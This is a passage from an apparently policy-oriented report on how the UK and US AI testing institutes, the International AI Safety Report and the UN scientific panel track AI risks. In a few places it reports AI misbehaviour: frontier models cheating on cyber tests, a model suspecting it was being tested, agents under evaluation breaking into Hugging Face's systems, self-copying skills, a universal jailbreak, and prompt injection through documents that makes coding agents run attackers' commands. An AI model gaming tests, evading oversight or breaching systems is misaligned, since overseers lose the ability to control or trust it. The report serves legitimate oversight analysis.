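Once a worrying ability appears in a closed model, the lag is roughly how long a government has to prepare before anyone can download a model with that ability. The institute warns that its measurement does not predict the lag of future models.

### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of its testing, and promised regular editions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation".

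The first edition draws on tests of more than 30 systems, focusing on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most models attempted each task ten times. The charts mostly track the best score any model had reached by a given date, so the lines can never fall, and they leave out the weaker models that many people use. The institute compared models with human experts where it could. Its questions were hard enough that people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry.

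Its main findings describe the position in 2025:

- Models could complete more than 40 percent of software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023.
- The length of cyber task that models could finish half the time was doubling about every eight months. The institute also tested the first model to complete any task that typically requires ten years of human experience.
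- On open-ended biology questions, the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the human experts. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.
- On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps.
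- The institute found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested.

The virus result is the most useful of these for policy because it measures what people can do with a model. But it concerns a written procedure, which takes laboratory skill to carry out. The institute checked some of the procedures in a laboratory, and in other internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

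Scores also depend on how much effort the testers put in. In one experiment, the institute spent two weeks improving the software that gave a model its tools and instructions. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also had to process only about 13 percent as much text as the original to reach a 25 percent success rate. An institute that tests a model once, in a hurry, could therefore report a dangerous ability as absent when better tools would have revealed it.

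The chapter on society comes closest to broad horizon scanning. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 percent had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. The institute also found that posts on an online forum for users of AI companions arrived at more than 30 times the usual rate during one service outage, and many users described symptoms of withdrawal. This is limited evidence from people who chose to discuss the subject online, but the institute could not have found it by testing models.

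Another study examined more than 1,000 published connectors that let AI agents use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, newly published connectors increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. The researchers used public listings, so they needed no agreement with a developer. They did not check whether the connectors worked as described, but the result was a good enough early sign of change to justify a closer look.

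Some of the institute's findings also contradicted common fears. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32 percent of chatbot users said they had used one to research the 2024 general election in the week before the vote. But in an experiment, people who researched political issues with AI gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who used a search engine. The institute noted that other studies had found otherwise.

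The report names no model or company, and the institute withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks. The institute says readers should not take the report as a forecast. It chose to study effects on society that follow closely from what models can do, which excluded broader economic and environmental change. The report contains nothing on jobs for young workers. A defence ministry would learn about cyber skills from it, but little about how other armed forces use AI.

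### Other institutes and their network

Some other national institutes do different work. Japan's, for instance, has published guidance on how organisations that use AI should respond when something goes wrong. The guidance is for security teams, senior managers and officials who write AI rules. It helps companies prepare for incidents, but governments cannot learn from it which incidents are becoming more common.

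The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The office's British and American counterparts lack these powers. With them, the office can pursue questions that companies would prefer to avoid. But its main purpose is to enforce the law, and enforcers usually focus on suspected breaches.

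The institutes share a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which the US institute founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although the strongest open-weight models come from there.

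The network of institutes has agreed on key practices for automated tests and listed the questions that remain open. Shared methods would let a small institute trust a larger one's results instead of repeating the work. But members mostly discuss how to measure models, so these methods don't help them see much beyond the models they test. The network could scan the horizon if each member also reported how people in its own country use AI. This would require little access to models and would suit members without a large developer in their country.

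### Political pressure on the US centre

In 2026 the Trump administration intervened in the US centre's work several times. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. In May the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

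The most serious intervention concerned publication. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings. Gizmodo reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of them, and that the executive order would let companies voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

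The case for secrecy is that a public account of how well a model attacks computer networks could guide criminals to the best tool, and that the National Security Agency has expertise the centre lacks. Senator Ted Budd accepted part of this argument in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), but asked the administration to let the centre publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

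The centre kept publishing some work. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 within five weeks of the reported order, then the joint test of Kimi K3 and an assessment of a later Z.ai model. It also published guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. But every model assessment that NIST lists since June 2026 is of a Chinese model. Before the centre's first renaming, it and the UK institute had published a joint test of a model ahead of its release. Americans now get very little official test information about the domestic products that most of them use.

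Its influence inside the government is also weak, and fast testing is of limited use when officials can ignore the results. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, then came under pressure from senior officials to reopen access. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' technical capabilities, and his office seems to have run its own tests only days before the models went offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders.

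Transformer favours a stronger centre and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports work on AI safety, so it may have chosen evidence that supports that view. However, the removals and the narrower publications are publicly documented. Transformer also says that the centre continues to test frontier models and has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

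The UK institute has had an easier time. Its studies of emotional dependence and voting appeared in the *Trends Report* ten months after its name changed from "Safety" to "Security", which critics could read as a retreat from questions about society. In September 2026 the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The institute will help to write them but does not want to impose requirements on developers, according to UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

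According to the same document, risks now emerge while a company is still developing a system, which is a problem for institutes that test models shortly before release. The institute proposes working with developers on better practices, which again depends on their cooperation. Outsiders can learn more when a company cooperates. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 assessment of how fast the company's models were improving.

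Testing is becoming less reliable too. In July 2026 the UK institute found that all five frontier models it checked had cheated on cyber tasks (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

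### The institutes as horizon scanners

The two institutes cover the six fields of a broad scan unevenly:

| Field | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Strong, including some unreleased models | Strong, but publishes mainly on Chinese models |
| What developers do internally | Partial: tests models on simplified AI research tasks | Partial: sees models under voluntary agreements |
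| Companies, chips and money | Little, apart from the gap between open and closed models | Some, through its work on competition with China |
| Use and harm in society | Good on emotional support, politics and finance, with no study of jobs | Some, on the adoption of foreign systems |
| Military and security uses | Strong on cyberattacks and biological misuse, weak on armed forces | Strong on cyber, biological and chemical risks, with other agencies handling classified cyber tests |
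| Law and international politics | Helps to develop standards, with no regular survey | Promotes American interests abroad, with no neutral survey |

The gaps in the table come from what governments asked the institutes to do, and more money alone would not close them. An institute with a larger budget and the same mandate would probably run more cyber and biology tests. The UK institute's study of financial connectors suggests that a small team could widen the view cheaply by searching public sources in all six fields and passing anything odd to the testers or another department.

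Neither institute has much formal independence. Each belongs to a government department, and officials can replace its head. Both also rely on developers for access to unreleased models, so a company that disliked a published finding could give them less access to its next model. The UK institute reduces that risk by leaving names out of its published findings, but this also removes much of the pressure on companies with poor safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment had better protection, since it answered to both parties in Congress.

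The institutes are much stronger on expertise. Their staff include people who have worked at leading developers, and agreements give them information that no public source contains. The UK institute tests unreleased models and tells developers about vulnerabilities that an outsider could not have found. Most of this expertise is in computing, biology and security. The institutes would need different people to judge how AI affects employment or relations between states.

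The institutes publish some kinds of work faster than others. An assessment of a single open-weight model can appear within two or three weeks, far sooner than a study by the Office of Technology Assessment. The *Trends Report* came out about two months after its cut-off for new models, but some of its results were already two years old, and officials and companies had seen them much earlier. Findings can spread quickly within the British government because the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, but that depends on one person holding both jobs. No American official is legally required to listen to the US centre.

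## Can the International AI Safety Report keep up with its subject?

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment in which appointed experts summarize existing research for governments, without doing new experiments. It covers more subjects than the testing institutes do, and governments as different as China, Kenya and the United Kingdom nominate people to comment on drafts. But the writers depend on published evidence, and AI often changes while they are still checking that evidence. The team acknowledged the problem in 2025 and began issuing short updates between editions. No update seems to have appeared since the second edition in February 2026.

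### From Bletchley to the second edition

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, thirty nations agreed there to support an independent international report on frontier AI. As host, the United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead the work, which it first called the "State of Science" report. When the government announced the advisory panel in February 2024, it said that good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, had inspired the guiding principles.

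Those principles, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), promised a first report in two versions, both during 2024. The interim version came out on time, but the full one slipped into the next January. Five publications have appeared in all:

| Publication | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | First summary of the evidence, for the Seoul summit |
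| First edition | 29 January 2025 | Full assessment, for the Paris summit |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and what they mean for risks |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | Full assessment, for the summit in India |

The first edition was the work of 96 experts. More than 100 contributed to the second, by Bengio and colleagues, which is 220 pages long and cites 1,451 references.

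### Who writes it, and who can object

Bengio has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl ran the second edition with a team of more than 30. Specialists outside the team read the early drafts. The writers then combined the drafts into one and sent it to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the developers could comment on descriptions of their own products. The writers decided which comments to accept.

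Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of the panel, which includes government officials and academics. Under the 2024 rules, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that the whole panel can accept. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their objections printed in a footnote or an appendix. Governments therefore cannot delete sentences from Bengio's text, and have much less control than they do at the IPCC, where they approve the summary of each report line by line. The drawback is that governments can more easily ignore text they never approved.

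The rules also forbid policy recommendations. The second edition's chapter on risk management describes methods such as testing models before release, reporting incidents and layering several safeguards, and explains where each method fails, but it does not advise governments to require any of them. This probably makes it easier for countries with very different laws to support the same text, but it also means that governments must get policy advice elsewhere.

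The secretariat organises the reviews and supports the writers. In 2026 it had nine people from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec where Bengio works. The British government commissioned the series, employs the AI Security Institute's staff and owns the copyright. It states that no government or company influenced the first edition's content.

### The United States and the second edition

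American officials helped prepare the second edition, but the United States did not back the final text. The American nominee in the first edition was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. The UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, names Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still described a panel from 30 countries. The panel in the February 2026 edition has 29, with only the United States missing.

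Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public reason. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, so its refusal to sign may have had little to do with the text.

The project still had American expertise after the loss. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon were among the writers, and American companies reviewed the draft. But panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and nobody now has that job in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The network of AI safety institutes has the opposite gap, since it includes the United States but not China.

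### How old the evidence is

Work on the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out 55 days later. In between, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's on several hard tests, including one of abstract reasoning that the report's chair, Bengio, had until recently thought was out of reach. He therefore opens the report with a note asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the team finished writing. The second edition had a similar gap between writing and publication.

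Two months is quick for a document of this size. A longer delay comes before the writers begin, because they can't assess a development until somebody has studied it and published the results. Test scores come out quickly, but evidence about jobs or productivity takes much longer because companies first need time to adopt a tool.

By October 2025 the team had concluded that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first Key Update, added that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gave examples:

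- The best models answered about 5 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 subjects, at the start of 2025. By October they answered about 25 percent.
- The software and research tasks that the best systems could finish half the time grew from about 40 minutes of human work in January to more than two hours in August.
- Leading models' success rate at reproducing attacks on real software flaws, in one attempt, rose from below 10 percent to almost 30 percent.

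The team added new scores and also examined how far to trust them. A study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, had found that as much as 35 percent of the text in some models' answers matched the test word for word, a sign that the models had memorised it. On a newer test designed to avoid this, the best model without outside tools solved 53 percent of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. A legislator reading company announcements would have seen only scores like those on SWE-bench Verified.

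The second Key Update covered safeguards. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, but nobody knew how well the frameworks worked in practice.

The team produced four publications in about a year, then stopped. According to the Australian government's *First key update* (2025), that update came out eight and a half months after the first edition. A similar schedule would have brought another update in October 2026. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a page revised in June 2026, still mentions only two updates, and no later one seems to exist. Bengio has meanwhile been co-chairing the UN scientific panel on AI, which published its own short brief in September. If he and the same pool of researchers are now writing for the panel, that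 may be why the updates ended.

### Three statements from 2025

The first edition is old enough to compare with later events. Its statements about the pace of progress, cyberattacks and loss of control are good tests because different conclusions would have led governments to act differently.

Bengio wrote that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had been similarly uncertain eight months earlier. This wide range reflected real disagreement among experts, but no outcome could have proved it wrong. Progress turned out to be rapid. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, was about 25 percent in October 2025 and had more than tripled by July 2026.

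The first edition also projected that, if trends continued, some models would by the end of 2026 use roughly 100 times as much computing power for training as the largest models of 2023. When the team looked back at 2025, however, it found that models had improved largely without larger training runs. Developers had refined models better after the initial training and let them use more computing power to work through each question. The first edition's main text described this use of more computing power per question as promising. Bengio's late note about o3 gave it much more weight and suggested that it might overcome earlier limitations, which turned out to be a better guide to 2025. He could write the note in weeks because he did not need to wait for a body of research to form.

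The team tried to be more specific in the second edition. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts and with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030. Stagnation is still one of them, but readers can now see what would have to happen for each to come true.

On cyberattacks, the first edition described AI as capable of low- and medium-complexity tasks and noted that state-sponsored groups were exploring its use to survey targets. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI agent had found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in the software used for one competition. By then, attackers were using AI in real operations. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, July 2026) reported that OpenAI had at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had already restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable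 over their cyber abilities.

The first edition thus identified the right danger and the right direction, but a minister could not have learned from it that within about 18 months a government would be asking companies to hold back products. Both editions left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more.

Loss of control is the hardest case to judge. In 2025 Bengio defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and reported a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. The second edition repeated that judgement in February 2026. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The UN panel concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability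 to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

The statement still held for the extreme case Bengio had defined, because people stopped the agents. But the UN panel used a broader definition, under which humans lose control when they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the breach comes much closer to meeting it. An official who read in February that current systems could not pose the risk might reasonably have set the subject aside for a year.

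The first edition did contain a useful but less prominent warning. Bengio listed abilities that AI would probably need before people could lose control of it, including gaining unauthorised access to computer systems and evading human oversight, and described modest progress on them. Someone who had tracked these abilities month by month would have been better prepared than someone who remembered only the consensus.

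### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that both editions cover only general-purpose AI, leaving out systems built for a single job, such as recognising faces. Bengio replied in 2025 that general-purpose AI had advanced particularly fast and that researchers had studied its risks less. The second edition is narrower still, concentrating on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, along with the first edition's sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries that can and cannot afford AI research.

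The Indian government seems to have wanted more on such subjects. In his foreword, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the impacts the edition reviews, although no section has that title, and he calls for fair access to computing power and data. Bengio and colleagues answer that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, that careful analysis is most useful where understanding is weakest, and that the UN panel would cover the broader effects. That is a sensible way for two groups to divide their work, but it left a gap in early 2026 because the UN panel had not yet published its first report.

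A second complaint is that the report focuses too much on severe and speculative dangers. Critics can point to the strong public views of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, who has the final word on a text that is supposed to be neutral. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told governments that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. He also leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, rejects the idea that AI threatens human existence.

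The report is more balanced than the complaint suggests. The first edition began its account of risks with harms that people were already suffering, such as scams and fake sexual images. The second reports no effect on overall employment so far, only signs of falling demand for young workers in some occupations. Two of its contributors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are well known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do. The report also states where experts disagree, as the 2024 rules require. It still leans towards danger, however, because both editions mostly leave out the benefits of AI. Bengio acknowledged in 2025 that these were vast and that policymakers needed to weigh them too.

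Critics can also point out that developers hold many of the most important facts. Bengio and colleagues relied on AI companies' security analyses to show that attackers use AI, and on companies' own tests to show that some models might help novices make biological weapons. Both claims could be correct, but companies decide which of their tests to publish. Bengio also noted in 2025 that much of the research needed to assess biological and chemical risks is classified.

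The team's reply is partly practical. Because the field moves so quickly, the 2024 rules accept sources that have not been peer reviewed, provided the sources are of high quality and the writers explain their limits. Waiting for academic journals would make the evidence much older. Bengio and colleagues also discuss the weakness openly, including the "evaluation gap", their term for the failure of tests before release to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. But this does not provide the missing information, and the writers have no power to request unpublished results.

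The last objection is that the series has no permanent home. The 2024 rules covered only the first report and asked the secretariat to look into options for continuing. In 2025 the British government agreed to keep providing the secretariat until countries found a suitable long-term international home, and confirmed Bengio as chair for that year only. The countries had still not announced a home when the second edition appeared. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the report's Office of the Chair, describes the same arrangement, in which Britain commissions the report and the UK institute houses the secretariat. The authors still trace their mandate to the Bletchley summit. That mandate comes with no budget, and a new British government could end its support without consulting the other nations.

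### Coverage, independence, expertise and speed

Of the six fields in a broad scan of advanced AI, the second edition covers model capabilities best. It explains how developers train models, what the models can do, where they fail and how they might improve by 2030. It also covers use and harm in society well, with sections on jobs, crime, manipulation and people's ability to think for themselves. Millions of people use AI companions, for example, and the authors report that a small share of them show patterns of growing loneliness.

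The edition covers the other four fields less well. It describes developers' internal work mainly through what companies choose to publish, such as the safety frameworks that 12 of them issued or revised in 2025. It reports on investment in data centres, but it no longer has sections on market concentration and the research divide, so it includes little on which companies and countries are gaining power. Its military and security coverage is strong on cyberattacks and biological weapons but not on armed forces. It covers rules for developers but leaves out most of international politics.

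The authors have shown independence from governments. When the United States declined to sign, Bengio published anyway, and the other nominees stayed. The team's independence from the United Kingdom is less certain. Ministers have not visibly interfered, and Bengio thanked them in 2025 for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence. But the UK government pays for much of the organisation, and the UK institute houses the secretariat and produces research that the writers may have to judge.

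The report's team has a wider range of expertise than any testing institute. Its writers and advisers include economists, security researchers, a biologist and specialists in law and policy, so it can assess a finding about jobs as competently as one about hacking. Its weakness is limited access to non-public information. The UK institute can examine a model before its release, while Bengio's writers usually learn what a model can do when everybody else does.

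The findings reach officials easily once published, though no government has to reply to them. Summits give ministers a date by which to read them, and the panel has included people close to decision-makers, such as Canada's chief science adviser. The secretariat has published the first edition's summary in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), on which scientists from many countries commented, draws partly on the series. But Bengio sat on the steering committee for the Consensus, so this is only modest evidence that the series has wider influence.

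The main obstacle to using the series for horizon scanning is its slowness. The writers can tell a government which findings to trust, but they depend on published research, and by December 2026 the newest evidence in their latest edition was a year old.

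## How independent, expert and fast is the UN scientific panel on AI?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to assess AI research for all member states. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, it has a permanent home, and its findings don't need any government's approval. It also examines more of AI's effects on society than the testing institutes or Bengio's team. But it may not study military AI, it has no right to unpublished information, and it has not published how much its donors give or what interests its members have declared.

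### The resolution and the members

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. It proposed a scientific panel and a global forum, and governments included both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel and the forum by consensus in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every member state and cannot make rules.

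The panel must write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Dialogue. The report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel may also publish thematic briefs on subjects of its choice and update the Assembly up to twice a year.

The United Nations received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States had just declined to sign the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, so two international assessments of AI now lack the support of the country with most of the leading developers.

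The panel nevertheless includes two Americans, because members serve as individuals. The 21 men and 19 women come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country, and serve three-year terms. Most are computer scientists, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* also profiles a philosopher, a physicist, a physician and Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights online. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected two co-chairs, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Bengio, who also leads another assessment.

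The resolution limits the panel to "the non-military domain". In its preliminary report, the panel takes this to exclude autonomous weapons and any military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. It can still write about criminals who use AI to attack computer networks or terrorists who might use it to make a pathogen. The boundary is awkward because the same model can find flaws in a bank's software and a defence ministry's. Governments will need another source of information on how other armed forces use AI.

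### How the panel wrote its preliminary report

The panel had four months between its first meeting and the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 to produce a report. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that a comprehensive report was impossible in that time, so the members settled on a preliminary one (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

The members divided into seven working groups, covering:

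- the science of AI
- its uses in fields such as health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- the management and governance of AI

Each member ranked the groups and chose the one where they could contribute most. Everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, which made it less likely that two groups would contradict each other. A volunteer kept each group on schedule.

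In April the members met in Madrid for three days and agreed on what the report should contain. They also set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to handle urgent decisions. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and the panel held more than 60 online meetings in all. At the launch, Ressa said the members had written the text in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May, according to UN Transcripts' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*.

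This was fast, but it left little room for outside checks. The panel describes the preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, and in June Bengio was still talking of "potentially" setting up a way to consult them. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, goes through several rounds of comment from outside specialists, governments and companies. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN under-secretary-general whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, said in the UN press release that the findings were "independently verified", which overstates the checking because outside review had hardly begun.

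### What the report covers

The report runs to 58 pages with 386 references. It covers the speed of AI progress, but its most distinctive parts concern people whom AI serves badly. For example, one study found that machine translation told speakers of Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that they had received "intravenous insecticides" when the original said antibiotics. Another study estimated that people had used photographs of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South to make sexualised deepfakes.

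The panel also reports that the annualised revenue of leading AI companies rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026, and that private firms produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025. American institutions produced 59 of those models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13.

The panel cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documents that widely used coding agents would read. The agents ran the attackers' commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. The panel also reports that extra training could make a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and that false claims from such models persuaded people as well as true ones did. These findings would be more useful to a ministry responsible for elections than a model's score in mathematics.

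Much of this material fills gaps that Bengio's team left when it narrowed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report.

### Gaps and disagreements

The panel lists examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether gains on single tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies
- how AI will change the labour market
- how far AI really helps people outside governments to make biological or chemical weapons
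- the environmental cost of AI, for which no standard measure exists
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware
- whether laws, standards and company policies on AI work
- how the effects of AI on individuals add up to effects on societies

The entry on laws and policies is the most surprising, since so many governments are writing them. The panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that few have any measure of their real effect. It also warns that research on the impact of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. The list is valuable to research funders, but it contains only known questions, and horizon scanning should also find questions that nobody has asked.

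The panel is less open about its own disagreements. Its mandate is to document both consensus and dispute among scientists, but the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had agreed easily across national lines on most issues. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the group sought middle ground, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

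The text records some disputes among researchers. For instance, it notes that economists' forecasts diverge because they assume different rates of adoption, and that experts disagree about whether AI influenced particular elections. It does not show where the 40 members themselves disagreed. By comparison, advisers who dissent from the International AI Safety Report can have their objections printed in it.

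A report that contains only what nearly everyone accepts will tend to leave out early signs of change, because usually only a few specialists take them seriously and most have not considered them. The panel could keep its consensus report and publish beside it a short list of concerns that only some members hold, so that governments see both.

### How it differs from the climate and biodiversity panels

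The United Nations already had two well-known models for such a body in the IPCC, the climate panel, and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares them with the AI panel. Its author, Tony Oweke, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

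| | Climate panel | Biodiversity platform | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who sets the questions | Governments help to define them | Governments help to define them | Members, within the resolution |
| Who approves the summary | Governments | Governments | Members |
| Who decides the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | A plenary of all member states | Two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |

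The older bodies are slow partly because governments and scientists review drafts so thoroughly. Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved, but getting their approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more political. A six-year cycle would be useless for AI, because the most capable models at its start would be long obsolete by its end.

Governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules. Oweke considers this a difficult task for 40 people who mostly meet online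 and mostly know little about UN politics.

The IPCC and IPBES plenaries decide how to manage conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. The AI panel lacks such government-approved rules, so if a powerful government attacked one of its findings, the members could not point to a procedure that the government had accepted. But they can change a bad procedure quickly, without the consent of nearly 200 states.

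At the launch, an AFP reporter asked whether the panel's refusal to make recommendations would weaken it. She said the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science thirty years ago, and that because this had not worked, many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. The UN had given the political work to the Global Dialogue, and scientists remained free to argue for policies outside the panel. Ressa had said earlier in the briefing that leaving out recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

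The separation makes sense, but not all governments have accepted it. On 19 June the Group of 77, speaking for the developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", which the panel could not provide without exceeding its mandate. The United States had voted against the panel's appointment, so the absence of recommendations was evidently not enough to win its support.

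### The dispute over independence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has strong safeguards against governments or UN officials editing its findings. It says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Each member has also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. In this respect, the panel is more independent than the IPCC.

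The panel's funding is a weaker point. In its preliminary report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund, and says it could not have done its work without them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report gives no amounts, does not separate cash from help in kind, and mentions no conditions. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

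The amounts would show how much power each donor has over the panel. A government that provides half the budget could stop the work by withdrawing, while one that provides a twentieth has little influence. Donor countries also have nationals on the panel. Germany has two, and the Japanese member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under his country's Cabinet Office. He serves on the panel as an individual, and nothing suggests that he has done otherwise, but publishing the donation amounts would make that easier to believe.

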